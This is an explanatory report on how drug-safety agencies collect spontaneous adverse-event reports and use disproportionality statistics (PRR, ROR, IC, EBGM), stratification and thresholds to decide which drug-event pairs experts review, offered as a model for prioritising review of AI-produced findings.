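# Drug-safety signal detection as a model for choosing which AI-produced findings experts review

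## How reports of suspected side effects are collected and why experts cannot read them all

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm, and most of it happens after a medicine has gone on sale. It relies mainly on spontaneous reports, which patients, clinicians and companies send in, outside any planned study, when they suspect that a medicine has caused harm. Regulators in the United States and the European Union hold tens of millions of these reports, and so does a centre in Uppsala, Sweden, that works for the World Health Organization (WHO). They use computers to screen the reports for drug-event pairs, each of which combines one medicine with one medical event, such as aspirin with stomach bleeding. A program counts how often each pair appears, compares the count with the number expected from the rest of the database, and passes the unusual pairs to experts.

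AI systems can now produce proofs, software bug reports and research findings faster than specialists can check them, which creates a similar shortage of expert time. Drug-safety agencies have used statistics to help choose which reports experts review since the late 1990s, long enough for researchers to have measured where the method goes wrong.

### What trials leave unknown

Before a regulator approves a new medicine, companies test it on volunteers, but too few to reveal a rare harm. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) counted the participants for 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases.

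If none of *n* trial participants suffers a given event, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* sets out this "rule of 3" for drug-safety staff. The rule gives the largest risk *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no events: (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The limit is about 1 in 600 for 1,787 participants and 1 in 111 for 333. If an event never occurred among 1,787 trial participants, the medicine could therefore still cause almost 1,700 cases of it in a million users.

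Harms that appear late are even harder to detect. Under an international guideline from the 1990s, companies should test medicines meant for long-term use on at least 1,000 people, including 300 treated for six months and 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues could confirm the six-month standard for 83 of 154 ordinary long-term medicines and for only 1 of 101 orphan ones. The figure was often missing from the approval documents, so the real shares may be higher. Even companies that fully comply may follow only about a hundred people for a year, which is too short to reveal a cancer that takes a decade to appear.

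Trial participants also differ from patients in ordinary care, who more often have other illnesses and take other medicines at the same time, according to *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010). The report comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings regulators and companies together to write guidance.

### Thalidomide and the first reporting systems

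Thalidomide brought this gap to public attention. Doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused limb deformities in their babies. In 1961 an Australian doctor, McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* that as much as 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had malformations, compared with the usual rate of about 1.5%. Lenz raised the same suspicion in Germany at about the same time. According to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, McBride's letter already contained the elements of a spontaneous report.

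Several countries set up reporting systems during the 1960s, and in 1968 ten of them formed the WHO's international monitoring programme. *WHODrug* recounts the programme's early history. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre was founded in 1978 to support the programme.

Two alert doctors could spot the harm thalidomide caused because the deformity hardly ever occurs otherwise. CIOMS ranks side effects by how hard they are to prove, and it counts this one as easy. Proving that some blood-pressure drugs cause a cough takes a large observational study, since so many people cough anyway. CIOMS calls a small increase in a common illness "virtually impossible" to prove. Spontaneous reports work best for side effects that, like thalidomide's, rarely occur without the drug.

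### From a patient to a database

Suppose a woman's skin turns yellow three weeks after she starts a new tablet. She or her doctor can report it to the national regulator or to the company that sells the drug. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's regulator, asks people to report even when they are unsure of the cause (*Reporting suspected side effects*, 2026). In the United States, doctors and patients report voluntarily, but companies must forward the reports they receive, within 15 days if the event is serious and unexpected. Most reports come through companies. De's *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* (2018) put their share at 95%.

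A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an event, a suspect medicine and an identifiable reporter. A good one also includes doses, dates, other medicines, test results and a written account of what happened. Many reporters leave these details out. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) found that 38.5% of the US reports it examined lacked even the patient's age.

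Before a computer can count reports, staff have to translate the reporter's words into standard terms. They code events using the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which arranges medical terms in levels from broad organ systems down to fine detail. Screening usually uses the second-finest level, called "preferred terms". The choice of term depends partly on chance, since one doctor may write "jaundice" and another "hepatitis" for much the same illness, and the two reports then add to different counts.

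Medicines have their own dictionaries, where the errors are more mundane. De's *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)* gives examples from the US database. Some reporters enter two cancer drugs as if they were one product, and the brand name Acidex can mean either of two different stomach medicines.

One report usually yields several pairs. If the woman with jaundice was taking two suspect drugs and also had nausea and a rash, her report adds one to the count for each of six pairs. In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) found 8,485 drugs and 24,537 preferred terms across four large databases. That makes some 208 million possible pairs, though most of them never occur.

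A month later, the patient's doctor sends her biopsy result, which arrives as a further report on the same case. Such a follow-up does little harm if it is linked to the first report, but unlinked duplicates can make one patient appear in the database as two. This can happen when the woman tells the company and her doctor tells the regulator. Published case reports cause the same problem, because every company that sells the drug may submit the same article. EMA runs a literature-monitoring service partly to prevent this.

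Software can find many duplicates by comparing drugs, events, dates, age, sex and region, but it makes mistakes. Panajotovikj and Mestres, who removed duplicates this way, warn that their procedure can discard genuine reports and leave some duplicates in. It is more likely to discard genuine reports when they contain few details, since two different patients can look alike if neither report gives an age.

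### The three large databases

The WHO's database, VigiBase, receives reports from more than 160 countries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), mainly for medicines other than vaccines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance and gives the database's size in its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

| Database | Reports at the end of 2025 | After removing or grouping repeats | Source |
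|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase (WHO) | 42.4 million | 39.5 million reports | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
| FAERS (US) | 26.3 million | 20.3 million reports | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
| EudraVigilance (EU) | 31.2 million | 17.9 million cases | EMA |

These figures can't be added together because the databases overlap. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that VigiBase contains more than half of what is in FAERS, and EMA forwarded over 650,000 reports to the WHO in 2025. EudraVigilance also includes about 2.2 million reports that concern clinical trials and are not spontaneous.

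On 11 March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace FAERS and the separate databases for vaccines, devices, food and other products, with reports published in real time instead of quarterly. The FDA describes AEMS on its website as "formerly" FAERS but still offers a FAERS dashboard and quarterly FAERS files, and researchers still use the old name for the drug reports.

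Sources also disagree on the total number of reports. Lakhan counted 32.8 million FAERS reports on the new dashboard's first day, about 6.5 million more than Panajotovikj and Mestres reported for the end of December. Fewer than 400,000 of the additional reports were received in 2026. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what each source counts as a report, but neither work explains it.

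### The missing denominator

With so many reports, it is tempting to read off how dangerous each drug is. That cannot be done, and the reason is simple arithmetic:

reports = people who took the drug × share of them who had the event × share of those events that someone reported

Only the number of reports is known, not how many people took the drug, how many had the event, or what share of events were reported. The same 100 reports of liver failure could therefore reflect very different risks. If a million people took the drug and one event in a hundred was reported, there were 10,000 cases, a risk of 1 in 100. If ten million took it and half the events were reported, there were 200 cases, a risk of 1 in 50,000. Some of those patients would have fallen ill without the drug.

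Sales figures can give a rough idea of how many people took a medicine, and CIOMS includes usage-adjusted reporting rates among the traditional methods. The share of events that go unreported is harder to estimate, and it changes because news coverage, lawsuits and the time a drug has been on the market all affect how many people report.

With 662,612 reports, the arthritis drug Humira tops Lakhan's list of American products. Lakhan warns against reading such a figure as a measure of risk. It partly reflects how many people take a product and how long it has been on sale.

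So agencies use the database to compare the share of this drug's reports that mention liver failure with the share for other drugs. If this drug's share is larger, the drug and liver failure show disproportionality. Disproportionality describes the reports and may or may not reflect an effect of the drug.

The reports still have value as evidence. CIOMS cites studies from 1999 to 2004 in which case reports were the only evidence behind 36% to 50% of the safety withdrawals examined. Regulators act on them after people have read the cases.

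### From a flag to a signal

The FDA received about 2.1 million reports in 2025. Reading them all at an assumed, fairly fast pace of ten minutes each would take about 190 people working full time. A rich country could pay for that, but separate readers could still miss a pattern. Five reports of liver failure with one new drug would go to five different readers, months apart, and none would have reason to think their case unusual. Someone has to bring the five reports together first, and counting does that with little effort. CIOMS had already judged manual review "no longer practical" in 2010, when a large system received several hundred thousand reports a year.

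The counting produces flags, which are drug-event pairs that pass a statistical threshold. The technical name for a flag is a "signal of disproportionate reporting", as defined in EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). The name is misleading because no person has judged anything at this point.

A potential signal is a pair that someone has picked out for detailed human review. The reason may be a flag, a journal article or a warning from another regulator.

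A flag becomes a signal when reviewers have looked at the evidence and think a causal link is likely enough to investigate further. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes such a link as "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". A signal in this sense is still a suspicion. Much of the literature uses the word more loosely, so a published "signal" may be only a flag.

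A statistic calculated from the reports is used to produce a worklist, which experts review and sometimes act on. In the EU, once EMA or a national agency has validated a signal, an expert from the responsible member state has 30 days to decide whether it should go to the EU's safety committee. If the expert decides that it should, the signal is called "confirmed", which means only that the committee should look into it. EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, while the committee took up 60 confirmed ones, some of which came from national agencies. The committee may then recommend a new warning in the product information, ask for more data, or leave the drug under routine monitoring.

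## How disproportionality statistics find unusual drug-event pairs

Disproportionality statistics measure how far the number of reports of a drug-event pair exceeds the number expected. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) dates the idea to the 1970s and says Stricker and Tijssen first put it into practice in 1992. Four versions are now in common use: the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), the reporting odds ratio (ROR), the information component (IC) and the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM).

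### The two-by-two table and the expected count

In a hypothetical database of 1,000,000 reports, 600 name a particular drug, 2,000 mention liver failure, and 12 do both. Sorting the reports by whether they name the drug and whether they mention liver failure gives four counts, which statisticians label *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

| | Liver failure | No liver failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | *a* = 12 | *b* = 588 | 600 |
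| All other drugs | *c* = 1,988 | *d* = 997,412 | 999,400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | *N* = 1,000,000 |

Liver failure appears in 0.2% of all reports. If the drug had no connection with it, about 0.2% of the drug's own 600 reports should mention it too. That gives the expected count, *E*:

*E* = (*a* + *b*) × (*a* + *c*) / *N* = 600 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 1.2

The database holds 12 such reports, ten times the expected 1.2. If reports arrived independently and at random, the probability of seeing 12 or more would be about six in a billion. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the excess, but many other explanations are possible.

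The 0.2% describes people who had a suspected reaction to something else, not the general population. Everyone in the database took a medicine, and almost everyone had something go wrong. In its guidance, EMA assumes that these reports cover a diverse mix of products, most of which do not cause the event. This assumption can fail badly when a single product accounts for a large share of the event's reports, which raises the expected count for every other drug.

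### The proportional reporting ratio and the reporting odds ratio

The PRR divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other drugs' reports:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (12 / 600) / (1,988 / 999,400) ≈ 10.1

This comes out slightly above the simple ratio of 10 because the comparison group leaves out the drug's own reports. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for random variation in the counts, is

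exp[ln PRR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*))]

or about 5.7 to 17.6 here. Nearly all of that width comes from the term 1/*a*. The other three cells are so much larger that adding another million unrelated reports to the database would hardly narrow the interval.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) introduced the PRR and tried it on the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected side effects. Among the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports, 481 drug-event pairs passed the paper's thresholds between 1996 and 1998. On inspection, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and the remaining 17%, about 80 pairs, needed further evaluation.

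The ROR uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = *ad* / *bc* ≈ 10.2

The ROR's 95% interval is exp[ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)], or about 5.8 to 18.2. The ROR and PRR are nearly equal when the event makes up a small share of both the drug's reports and those for other drugs, as it does here. The gap grows when the event is common. If it appeared in half of one drug's reports and a tenth of the others', the PRR would be 5 and the ROR 9.

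Either ratio gets round part of the missing-denominator problem, and a little algebra on the ROR shows how much. Suppose that *n* people take the drug and that a share *r* of them suffer liver failure. Suppose also that the chance of someone reporting a case is *u* × *v*, where *u* depends only on the drug (new drugs attract more reports) and *v* only on the event (doctors report liver failure more readily than headaches). With one event per report,

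*a* = *n* × *r* × *u* × *v*

*b* = *n* × *u* × *R*

where *R* adds up the risks of all the drug's other events, each weighted by how readily people report it. Dividing *a* by *b* removes both *n* and *u*. Treating all other drugs as one, with risks *r*₀ and *R*₀, makes *c*/*d* equal to *r*₀ × *v* / *R*₀. Dividing by that removes *v*:

ROR = (*r* / *r*₀) × (*R*₀ / *R*)

So nobody needs to know how many people took the drug, or how often doctors report its side effects in general. The first factor, *r*/*r*₀, is the relative risk, which is what a prescriber wants to know. The second depends on how many other reportable events happen to people who take the drug, so a drug that causes little else gets a higher ROR for the same risk of liver failure. The algebra also fails if something raises reporting for this one pair, such as a newspaper story about this drug and liver failure, because no value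 of *u* or *v* can account for the increase.

### Small counts and the information component

Ratios are unreliable when the expected count is tiny, as most are in these databases. For a drug with only five reports in the same database, the expected count for liver failure is 5 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01, so a single report of liver failure makes the observed count 100 times the expected one.

That ratio is ten times as high as the 12-report pair's, but it is almost no evidence of a real link between the drug and the event. Among a million pairs with an expected count of 0.01 each, about 10,000 would receive at least one report by chance, and each of those would have a ratio of 100 or more.

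The confidence intervals do not help here. For the single report, the ROR is 125 with an interval of about 14 to 1,117, so even the lower end looks high. The interval formula relies on an approximation that holds for large counts, not for a single report. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, warn that this reliance can inflate the share of false discoveries when analysts use the PRR or ROR. Users of the two ratios therefore usually require a minimum number of reports as well. When a cell is empty, the ROR is zero or requires division by zero. *Early postmarketing reporting patterns of resmetirom in FAERS*, a 2026 analysis of a new liver drug, avoids this by adding 0.5 to all four cells.

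Shrinkage is a more systematic remedy. It pulls a ratio towards 1, meaning no association, and pulls harder when there are few reports. The IC does this by adding one half to both counts before dividing:

IC = log₂[(*O* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5)]

*O* is the observed count, equal to *a*. On the base-2 logarithmic scale, 0 is neutral and each additional unit represents a doubling of the ratio. The IC for the 12-report pair is log₂(12.5/1.7), or about 2.9, a ratio of 7.4. For the single report it is log₂(1.5/0.51), or about 1.6, a ratio of 2.9. The 12-report pair now ranks above the single-report pair, reversing their earlier order.

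Adding 0.5 to the observed count *O* and the expected count *E* follows from a standard Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior, a description of which values are plausible before one sees the data, and updates it. The calculation assumes that *O* follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent random events) with mean λ*E*, where λ is the true ratio for the pair. The prior for λ is a gamma distribution, one of a flexible family of curves over positive numbers, with both parameters equal to 0.5 and hence a mean of 1. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data gives another gamma distribution, whose mean is (*O* + 0.5)/(*E* + 0.5). This is equivalent to starting every pair with half a report observed and half a report expected. Tan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a pair that has one report and an expected count of 0.01, whose ratio falls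 from 100 to 2.94.

Adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts has less effect as the number of reports grows. A raw ratio of 10 shrinks to 2.5 if it is based on one report, to 7.4 with 12 reports, and to 9.6 with 120.

The IC also has an interval. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a 2026 study of eye drops, uses these approximate 95% limits:

lower limit = IC − 3.3 × (*O* + 0.5)^(−0.5) − 2 × (*O* + 0.5)^(−1.5)

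upper limit = IC + 2.4 × (*O* + 0.5)^(−0.5) − 0.5 × (*O* + 0.5)^(−1.5)

The 12-report pair has limits of about 1.9 and 3.5, and the single-report pair has limits of about −2.2 and 3.2. A second report of the latter pair would raise its lower limit only to −0.3, and a third would raise it to 0.7. Under this formula, the IC's lower limit can exceed zero only if a pair has at least three reports, however small the expected count.

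Bate and colleagues introduced the IC in 1998 as part of a method called the Bayesian confidence propagation neural network, and many papers still use that name or its initials, BCPNN. For a single pair, the calculation involves nothing a reader today would recognise as a neural network. The original version had different priors, and its formula is almost exactly log₂[(*O* + 1)/(*E* + 1)]. It shrinks the estimate more, giving 2.6 instead of 2.9 for the 12-report pair. Norén and colleagues (2013) proposed the simpler version, which adds ½ to both *O* and *E*, for observed-to-expected ratios of any kind. They wanted a transparent transformation that would protect against spurious associations.

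Shrinkage can hide weak but real associations, as Fusaroli and colleagues point out. When a drug-event pair has two reports, the IC does not distinguish a real side effect from a coincidence.

### The empirical Bayes geometric mean

The IC's prior is the same for every database. DuMouchel proposed in 1999 that analysts should estimate the prior from the database itself, an approach that statisticians call empirical Bayes. Most pairs have a true ratio near 1, and a small minority have a much higher one. DuMouchel's prior therefore mixes two gamma distributions, usually one for each group:

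prior for λ = *w* × gamma(α₁, β₁) + (1 − *w*) × gamma(α₂, β₂)

A computer searches for the five numbers (*w*, α₁, β₁, α₂ and β₂) that make the counts in the whole table of drugs and events most probable. It then updates the mixture for each pair by adding the observed count to each α and the expected count to each β, and by shifting weight towards the component that gave the observed count the higher probability. The EBGM is the geometric mean of λ under the updated mixture, which is the exponential of the average of ln λ.

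In an invented example, the fitted prior has 95% of its weight on a group with a mean ratio of 1 (α₁ = β₁ = 4) and 5% on a group with a mean of 5 (α₂ = 1, β₂ = 0.2). Twelve reports when 1.2 are expected would be so improbable in the first group that the updated weight on the second rises from 5% to 99.7%. The EBGM is 8.9, close to the raw ratio of 10. One report when 0.01 are expected is weak evidence for either group, so the weight on the second rises only to 19%, and the EBGM is 1.6.

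Analysts often look instead at the lower end of the range, the EB05, which λ exceeds with 95% probability. The EB05 is about 5.4 for the pair with 12 reports and 0.5 for the pair with one.

| Statistic | 12 reports, 1.2 expected | 1 report, 0.01 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Observed / expected | 10 | 100 |
| PRR (95% interval) | 10.1 (5.7 to 17.6) | 100 (17 to 578) |
| ROR (95% interval) | 10.2 (5.8 to 18.2) | 125 (14 to 1,117) |
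| IC (95% interval) | 2.9 (1.9 to 3.5) | 1.6 (−2.2 to 3.2) |
| EBGM with the invented prior (EB05) | 8.9 (5.4) | 1.6 (0.5) |

Two gamma curves may be too few. Many pairs never occur, some because they are impossible, such as a tablet and an injection-site reaction, and real associations vary a great deal in strength. Tan and colleagues review several newer, more flexible priors. One starts with as many as 100 gamma components and lets most of their weights fall to zero. In simulations, these methods estimated the strength of associations better than the older Bayesian ones but were only about as good at deciding which pairs to flag, so the gain is modest for an agency that mainly wants a shortlist.

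### Why agreement among the four is weak evidence

Published analyses often calculate several of these statistics and treat agreement among them as confirmation. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* (2026) calls a pair a "high-confidence signal" if all four statistics pass their thresholds. *Post-marketing safety concerns with foscarbidopa/foslevodopa* (2026), on a treatment for Parkinson's disease, goes further and calls a pair a "confirmed safety signal" when the ROR and the IC both pass.

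But all four statistics are calculated from the same table, so a single problem in the data can make them all wrong even when they agree with one another. Suppose nine of the 12 liver-failure reports describe one patient. The true count is then four, and the PRR falls from 10.1 to 3.4, the ROR from 10.2 to 3.4 and the IC from 2.9 to 1.4. A miscoded event or a group of patients already prone to liver failure can also distort all four statistics.

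The atropine study gives the formula (*O* + 0.5)/(*E* + 0.5) for its ROR and the logarithm of the same expression for its IC. The two estimates therefore always agree on whether a pair falls above or below neutral.

Requiring all four statistics to agree rules out the tiny counts that make the PRR and ROR misleading, but the IC or the EBGM would have done that alone. The combined requirement just applies whichever condition is strictest. The bone study also checked its FAERS results in a second database, the public version of VigiBase. That is a better idea in principle, but the two databases overlap so much that many of the same reports may appear in both.

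*A comparison of measures of disproportionality for signal detection* (van Puijenbroek, Bate and colleagues, 2002) found that the measures different centres were using were broadly comparable once a drug-event pair had four or more reports. PROTECT, a later European research project involving regulators, companies and academics, similarly concluded that agencies can choose a statistic mainly for ease of use and interpretation, as an EMA official reports in *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* (Kurz, 2017). According to EMA's guidance, the rule an agency applies to the statistic affects performance much more than the choice of statistic does.

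### Comparing like with like

The methods described so far compare the drug with the whole database, which covers patients of all ages. Fusaroli and colleagues show how this can mislead. VigiBase holds 36 reports of growth retardation after polio vaccine, against 11 expected. But polio vaccine is given mostly to small children, who are also the patients in whom doctors notice poor growth. The excess disappears when reports are compared within age groups. Among children from 28 days to two years old there were 34 reports against 31 expected, and among those aged two to 11 there were none against 33 expected.

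Stratification deals with this by calculating an expected count within each group and adding the results. Return to the 12-report pair and suppose that 200,000 of the million reports concern children. Suppose also that children account for 1,800 of the 2,000 liver-failure reports and 500 of the drug's 600. The expected count becomes

*E* = (500 × 1,800 / 200,000) + (100 × 200 / 800,000) = 4.5 + 0.025 ≈ 4.5

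The observed-to-expected ratio falls from 10 to about 2.7. Most of the apparent excess came from the drug's use in children, whose reports in this invented database mention liver failure more often. Users of the EBGM commonly calculate the expected count this way from the start.

Subgrouping calculates a separate statistic for each group, which can reveal harm that the overall statistic misses because it affects only some of the people who take a drug. Fusaroli and colleagues found 297 reports of hepatitis with the antibiotic ceftriaxone across VigiBase, fewer than the 350 expected. But older patients had more reports than expected, with 58 against an expected 34 among those aged 75 to 86 and 31 against an expected 13 among those over 85.

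Comparing reports within one sex can also uncover an association that is hidden in the full database. Finasteride, which doctors prescribe mainly to men, has 59 reports of breast cancer in VigiBase against 47 expected, an unremarkable excess. Men rarely get breast cancer, so an expected count based on both sexes is too high for this drug. Among men alone, there were 47 reports against one expected. Whether finasteride is the cause remains uncertain because registry studies have given conflicting results.

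According to EMA, subgrouping consistently did better than stratification in tests. In large international databases, it was also better than the plain analysis at finding real side effects and avoiding false flags. Dividing reports by age and by country or region looked most useful. Small databases may not benefit, because dividing them leaves too few reports in each group.

Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, are much more sceptical of subgroup analysis. They argue that apparent differences between groups, such as men and women, can easily come from differences in prescribing or in who seeks medical care, and that small subgroups produce unstable numbers. Both positions can be right, because the tests measured whether subgroups help an agency decide which pairs to look at, while Hammad and colleagues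 mostly object to publishing subgroup results as findings. Missing data is a problem for either use, since many reports lack the patient's age and no method can put those in the right age group.

Analysts can also change the comparison group. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tested PRRs that compare a drug only with others from its therapeutic area, and mentions earlier suggestions such as leaving out chemotherapy when studying whether other drugs cause vomiting. Hammad and colleagues describe early analyses that linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs, with acute kidney injury. The association disappeared when researchers compared the drugs with other active treatments instead of with all other drugs. Narrower comparisons can also hide real side effects, particularly if the comparison drugs cause the same harm.

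Logistic regression tries to account for many influences at once by estimating how the odds that a report mentions an event vary with each drug on the report, the patient's age and sex, and any other variables in the model. This is useful when patients take several medicines. The blood-pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide has 512 reports of cough in VigiBase against 455 expected, but patients often take it with ACE inhibitors, which are known to cause cough. After Fusaroli and colleagues removed every report that mentioned an ACE inhibitor, 322 reports of cough remained against 331 expected. A regression that included both hydrochlorothiazide and ACE inhibitors could attribute the excess to the ACE inhibitors without discarding any reports.

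In *Large‐scale regression‐based pattern discovery* (2010), Caster, Norén and colleagues applied regression to the WHO's database. Regression has not replaced the two-by-two table. Fusaroli and colleagues think subgrouping often suits these data better, because regression needs complete and accurate information about each patient. If a report mentions diabetes, the patient probably has it, but a patient may also have diabetes that the report doesn't mention.

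### Testing all of a drug's events together

None of these adjustments deals with the sheer number of comparisons. A drug with reports of 1,000 different events gets 1,000 chances to produce a striking ratio by luck. Likelihood-ratio tests, which Huang and colleagues brought to drug safety in 2011, address this directly. For each event, the test calculates how much more probable the counts are if the event has its own reporting rate for this drug than if the drug makes no difference. With *n* as the drug's total reports,

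LR = (*a* / *E*)^*a* × [(*n* − *a*) / (*n* − *E*)]^(*n* − *a*)

For the 12-report pair, the LR is (12/1.2)^12 × (588/598.8)^588, or about 22 million. Simulating a harmless drug shows whether that is large. The computer distributes the drug's reports among events at random, in proportion to each event's share of the whole database, and records the largest LR. Repeating this thousands of times gives the distribution of the largest LR that arises by chance. The LR of the real drug's top event must exceed, say, 95% of those values.

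The simulation takes the maximum over all events, so the cut-off accounts for the number of events tested. Tan and colleagues describe extensions for whole drug classes and for tables with very many zeros. The tests do not correct the table itself, so a duplicate report or a badly chosen comparison group distorts them as much as it distorts a PRR.

### What a high value does not show

The PRR compares shares of reports, so a PRR of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. Suppose a rumour prompts 600 more people to report nausea with the drug. The drug's total doubles to 1,200 reports, the 12 liver-failure reports now make up 1% of them instead of 2%, and the PRR drops from 10 to 5, even though the risk of liver failure has not changed. For the same reason, a drug with a PRR of 10 may be no more dangerous than a competitor with a PRR of 5.

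Intervals account only for chance, so a value with a narrow interval can still be misleading. The 512 reports of cough with hydrochlorothiazide exceed the expected count by about an eighth. With that many reports, even this small excess puts the lower limit of the IC just above zero, although hydrochlorothiazide was the wrong drug to suspect.

Some evidence suggests that larger disproportionality values go with larger risks. Maciá-Martínez and colleagues compared disproportionality with relative risks from observational studies for 15 drug-event pairs and found a significant correlation. But as *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* points out, they chose pairs for which good evidence of harm had already led European regulators to act. Their result is therefore little help in judging an unexamined pair, where the drug may not cause the event at all.

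Hammad and colleagues describe an early analysis that found disproportionately many reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking cholesterol-lowering statins. The FDA investigated, and epidemiologists who later studied patients found no increased risk.

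## How thresholds, priority lists and ranking turn flags into a worklist

At the end of 2025, FAERS contained 1,616,441 flags and VigiBase 1,203,070, by Panajotovikj and Mestres's count. They flagged a drug-event pair if it had at least five reports and the lower limit of its PRR's 95% interval was above 1. They left out reports that mention a COVID-19 vaccine. This test flagged 21.1% of the pairs that occur at least once in FAERS and 16.1% of those in VigiBase. The databases cover fewer than 8,500 drugs, so FAERS has at least 190 flags per drug on average. At ten minutes a report, one person would need about 730 working years to read just five reports for each FAERS flag.

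A threshold separates flagged pairs from unflagged ones but doesn't rank the pairs in either group. It also gets easier to pass as reports accumulate, because the confidence interval narrows. A pair with five reports needs a PRR of about 2.4 to bring the lower limit above 1, while a pair with 100 reports needs about 1.2 and one with 10,000 needs only 1.02. Old flags also stay in the count, because a side effect that doctors have known about for 20 years still passes every time someone runs the test.

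Agencies therefore add filters to pick out the flags worth attention now. In 2014, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) began working down a ranked list instead.

### The cut-offs in use

EMA calculates the ROR separately for reports from Europe, North America, Japan, the rest of Asia and the rest of the world. According to Candore, Monzon and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non‑Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance*, it flags a pair that meets three conditions in at least one of these regions:

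- The lower limit of the ROR's 95% interval is above 1.
- There are at least five cases, or three if the medicine is on the EU's "additional monitoring" list, which includes many new medicines.
- The event is on EMA's list of Important Medical Events.

EMA leaves reports that come from lawsuits out of the calculation, though reviewers can still read them. Even with these conditions, the rule produced about 89,000 flags when Candore and colleagues applied it to substances in medicines with a single EU-wide approval.

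An older rule, which the UK regulator's staff used when they introduced the PRR in 2001, requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected with no association. For a rare pair it is roughly (*a* − *E*)²/*E*, and it exceeds 3.84 by chance alone about one time in 20.

The usual cut-off for the IC is a lower limit above zero, which UMC used for routine screening until 2014. The FDA has long used the EBGM, for which the usual cut-off is an EB05 of at least 2.

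The table applies the four rules to three hypothetical pairs. For each pair, all the reports come from one region, the event is on EMA's list, and the EB05 uses the invented prior from the earlier example.

| Rule | 100 reports, 70 expected | 12 reports, 1.2 expected | 3 reports, 0.5 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROR lower limit above 1, with EMA's minimum counts | Passes | Passes | Passes only under additional monitoring |
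| PRR at least 2, chi-squared at least 4, three reports | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| IC lower limit above 0 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| EB05 at least 2 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The 100-report pair has a ratio of 1.4, too low for the PRR and EB05 rules. It passes the other two rules because chance rarely produces an excess of 30 reports when 70 are expected. The three-report pair has a ratio of 6, but shrinkage lowers that so much that the pair fails both Bayesian rules.

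An agency that wants fewer flags can raise either the minimum number of reports or the minimum value of the statistic. *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016) showed that raising the minimum number of reports is the better trade-off. Raising the minimum from three reports to five reduced sensitivity (the share of known side effects that the rule flags) from 40.6% to 35.6%, but increased precision (the share of flags that match known side effects) from 11.0% to 15.3%.

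Raising the threshold for the lower limit above 1 lost more real side effects and removed fewer false flags. EMA explains in its guidance that a higher threshold can remove side effects whose risk the drug increases only modestly. It also reports that the lower limit worked better alone than with an extra minimum for the ratio itself, which counts against the older PRR rule.

Precision also falls the longer a medicine has been on the market, which is why EMA requires three reports for closely watched medicines and five for the rest.

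Under any fixed cut-off, the number of flags changes as the database grows. Since November 2017 the EU has required companies and national agencies to submit non-serious reports from Europe as well as serious ones. Candore and colleagues found that including non-serious reports increased the number of flags by 5.5%. When they replaced those reports with the same number of artificial ones, made by pairing the same drugs and events at random, flags still rose by 4.4%. Adding the real reports left precision at 13.6%, but most of the increase in flags would have happened even if the reports had contained no information about which drug caused what.

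### Leaving out what reviewers already know

Many flags, including most of those in the UK's first trial of the PRR, concern side effects that the product information already lists. UMC's staff check for these in their initial assessment and drop any pair that is already listed.

Automatically deleting every listed side effect would be risky, because a known effect can turn out to be more frequent or more severe than doctors thought. In 2025 the EU's safety committee examined new aspects of two known risks: a dangerous fall in white blood cells with the antipsychotic clozapine, and encephalitis (brain inflammation) after live chickenpox vaccines. EMA reports that both reviews led to changes in the product information.

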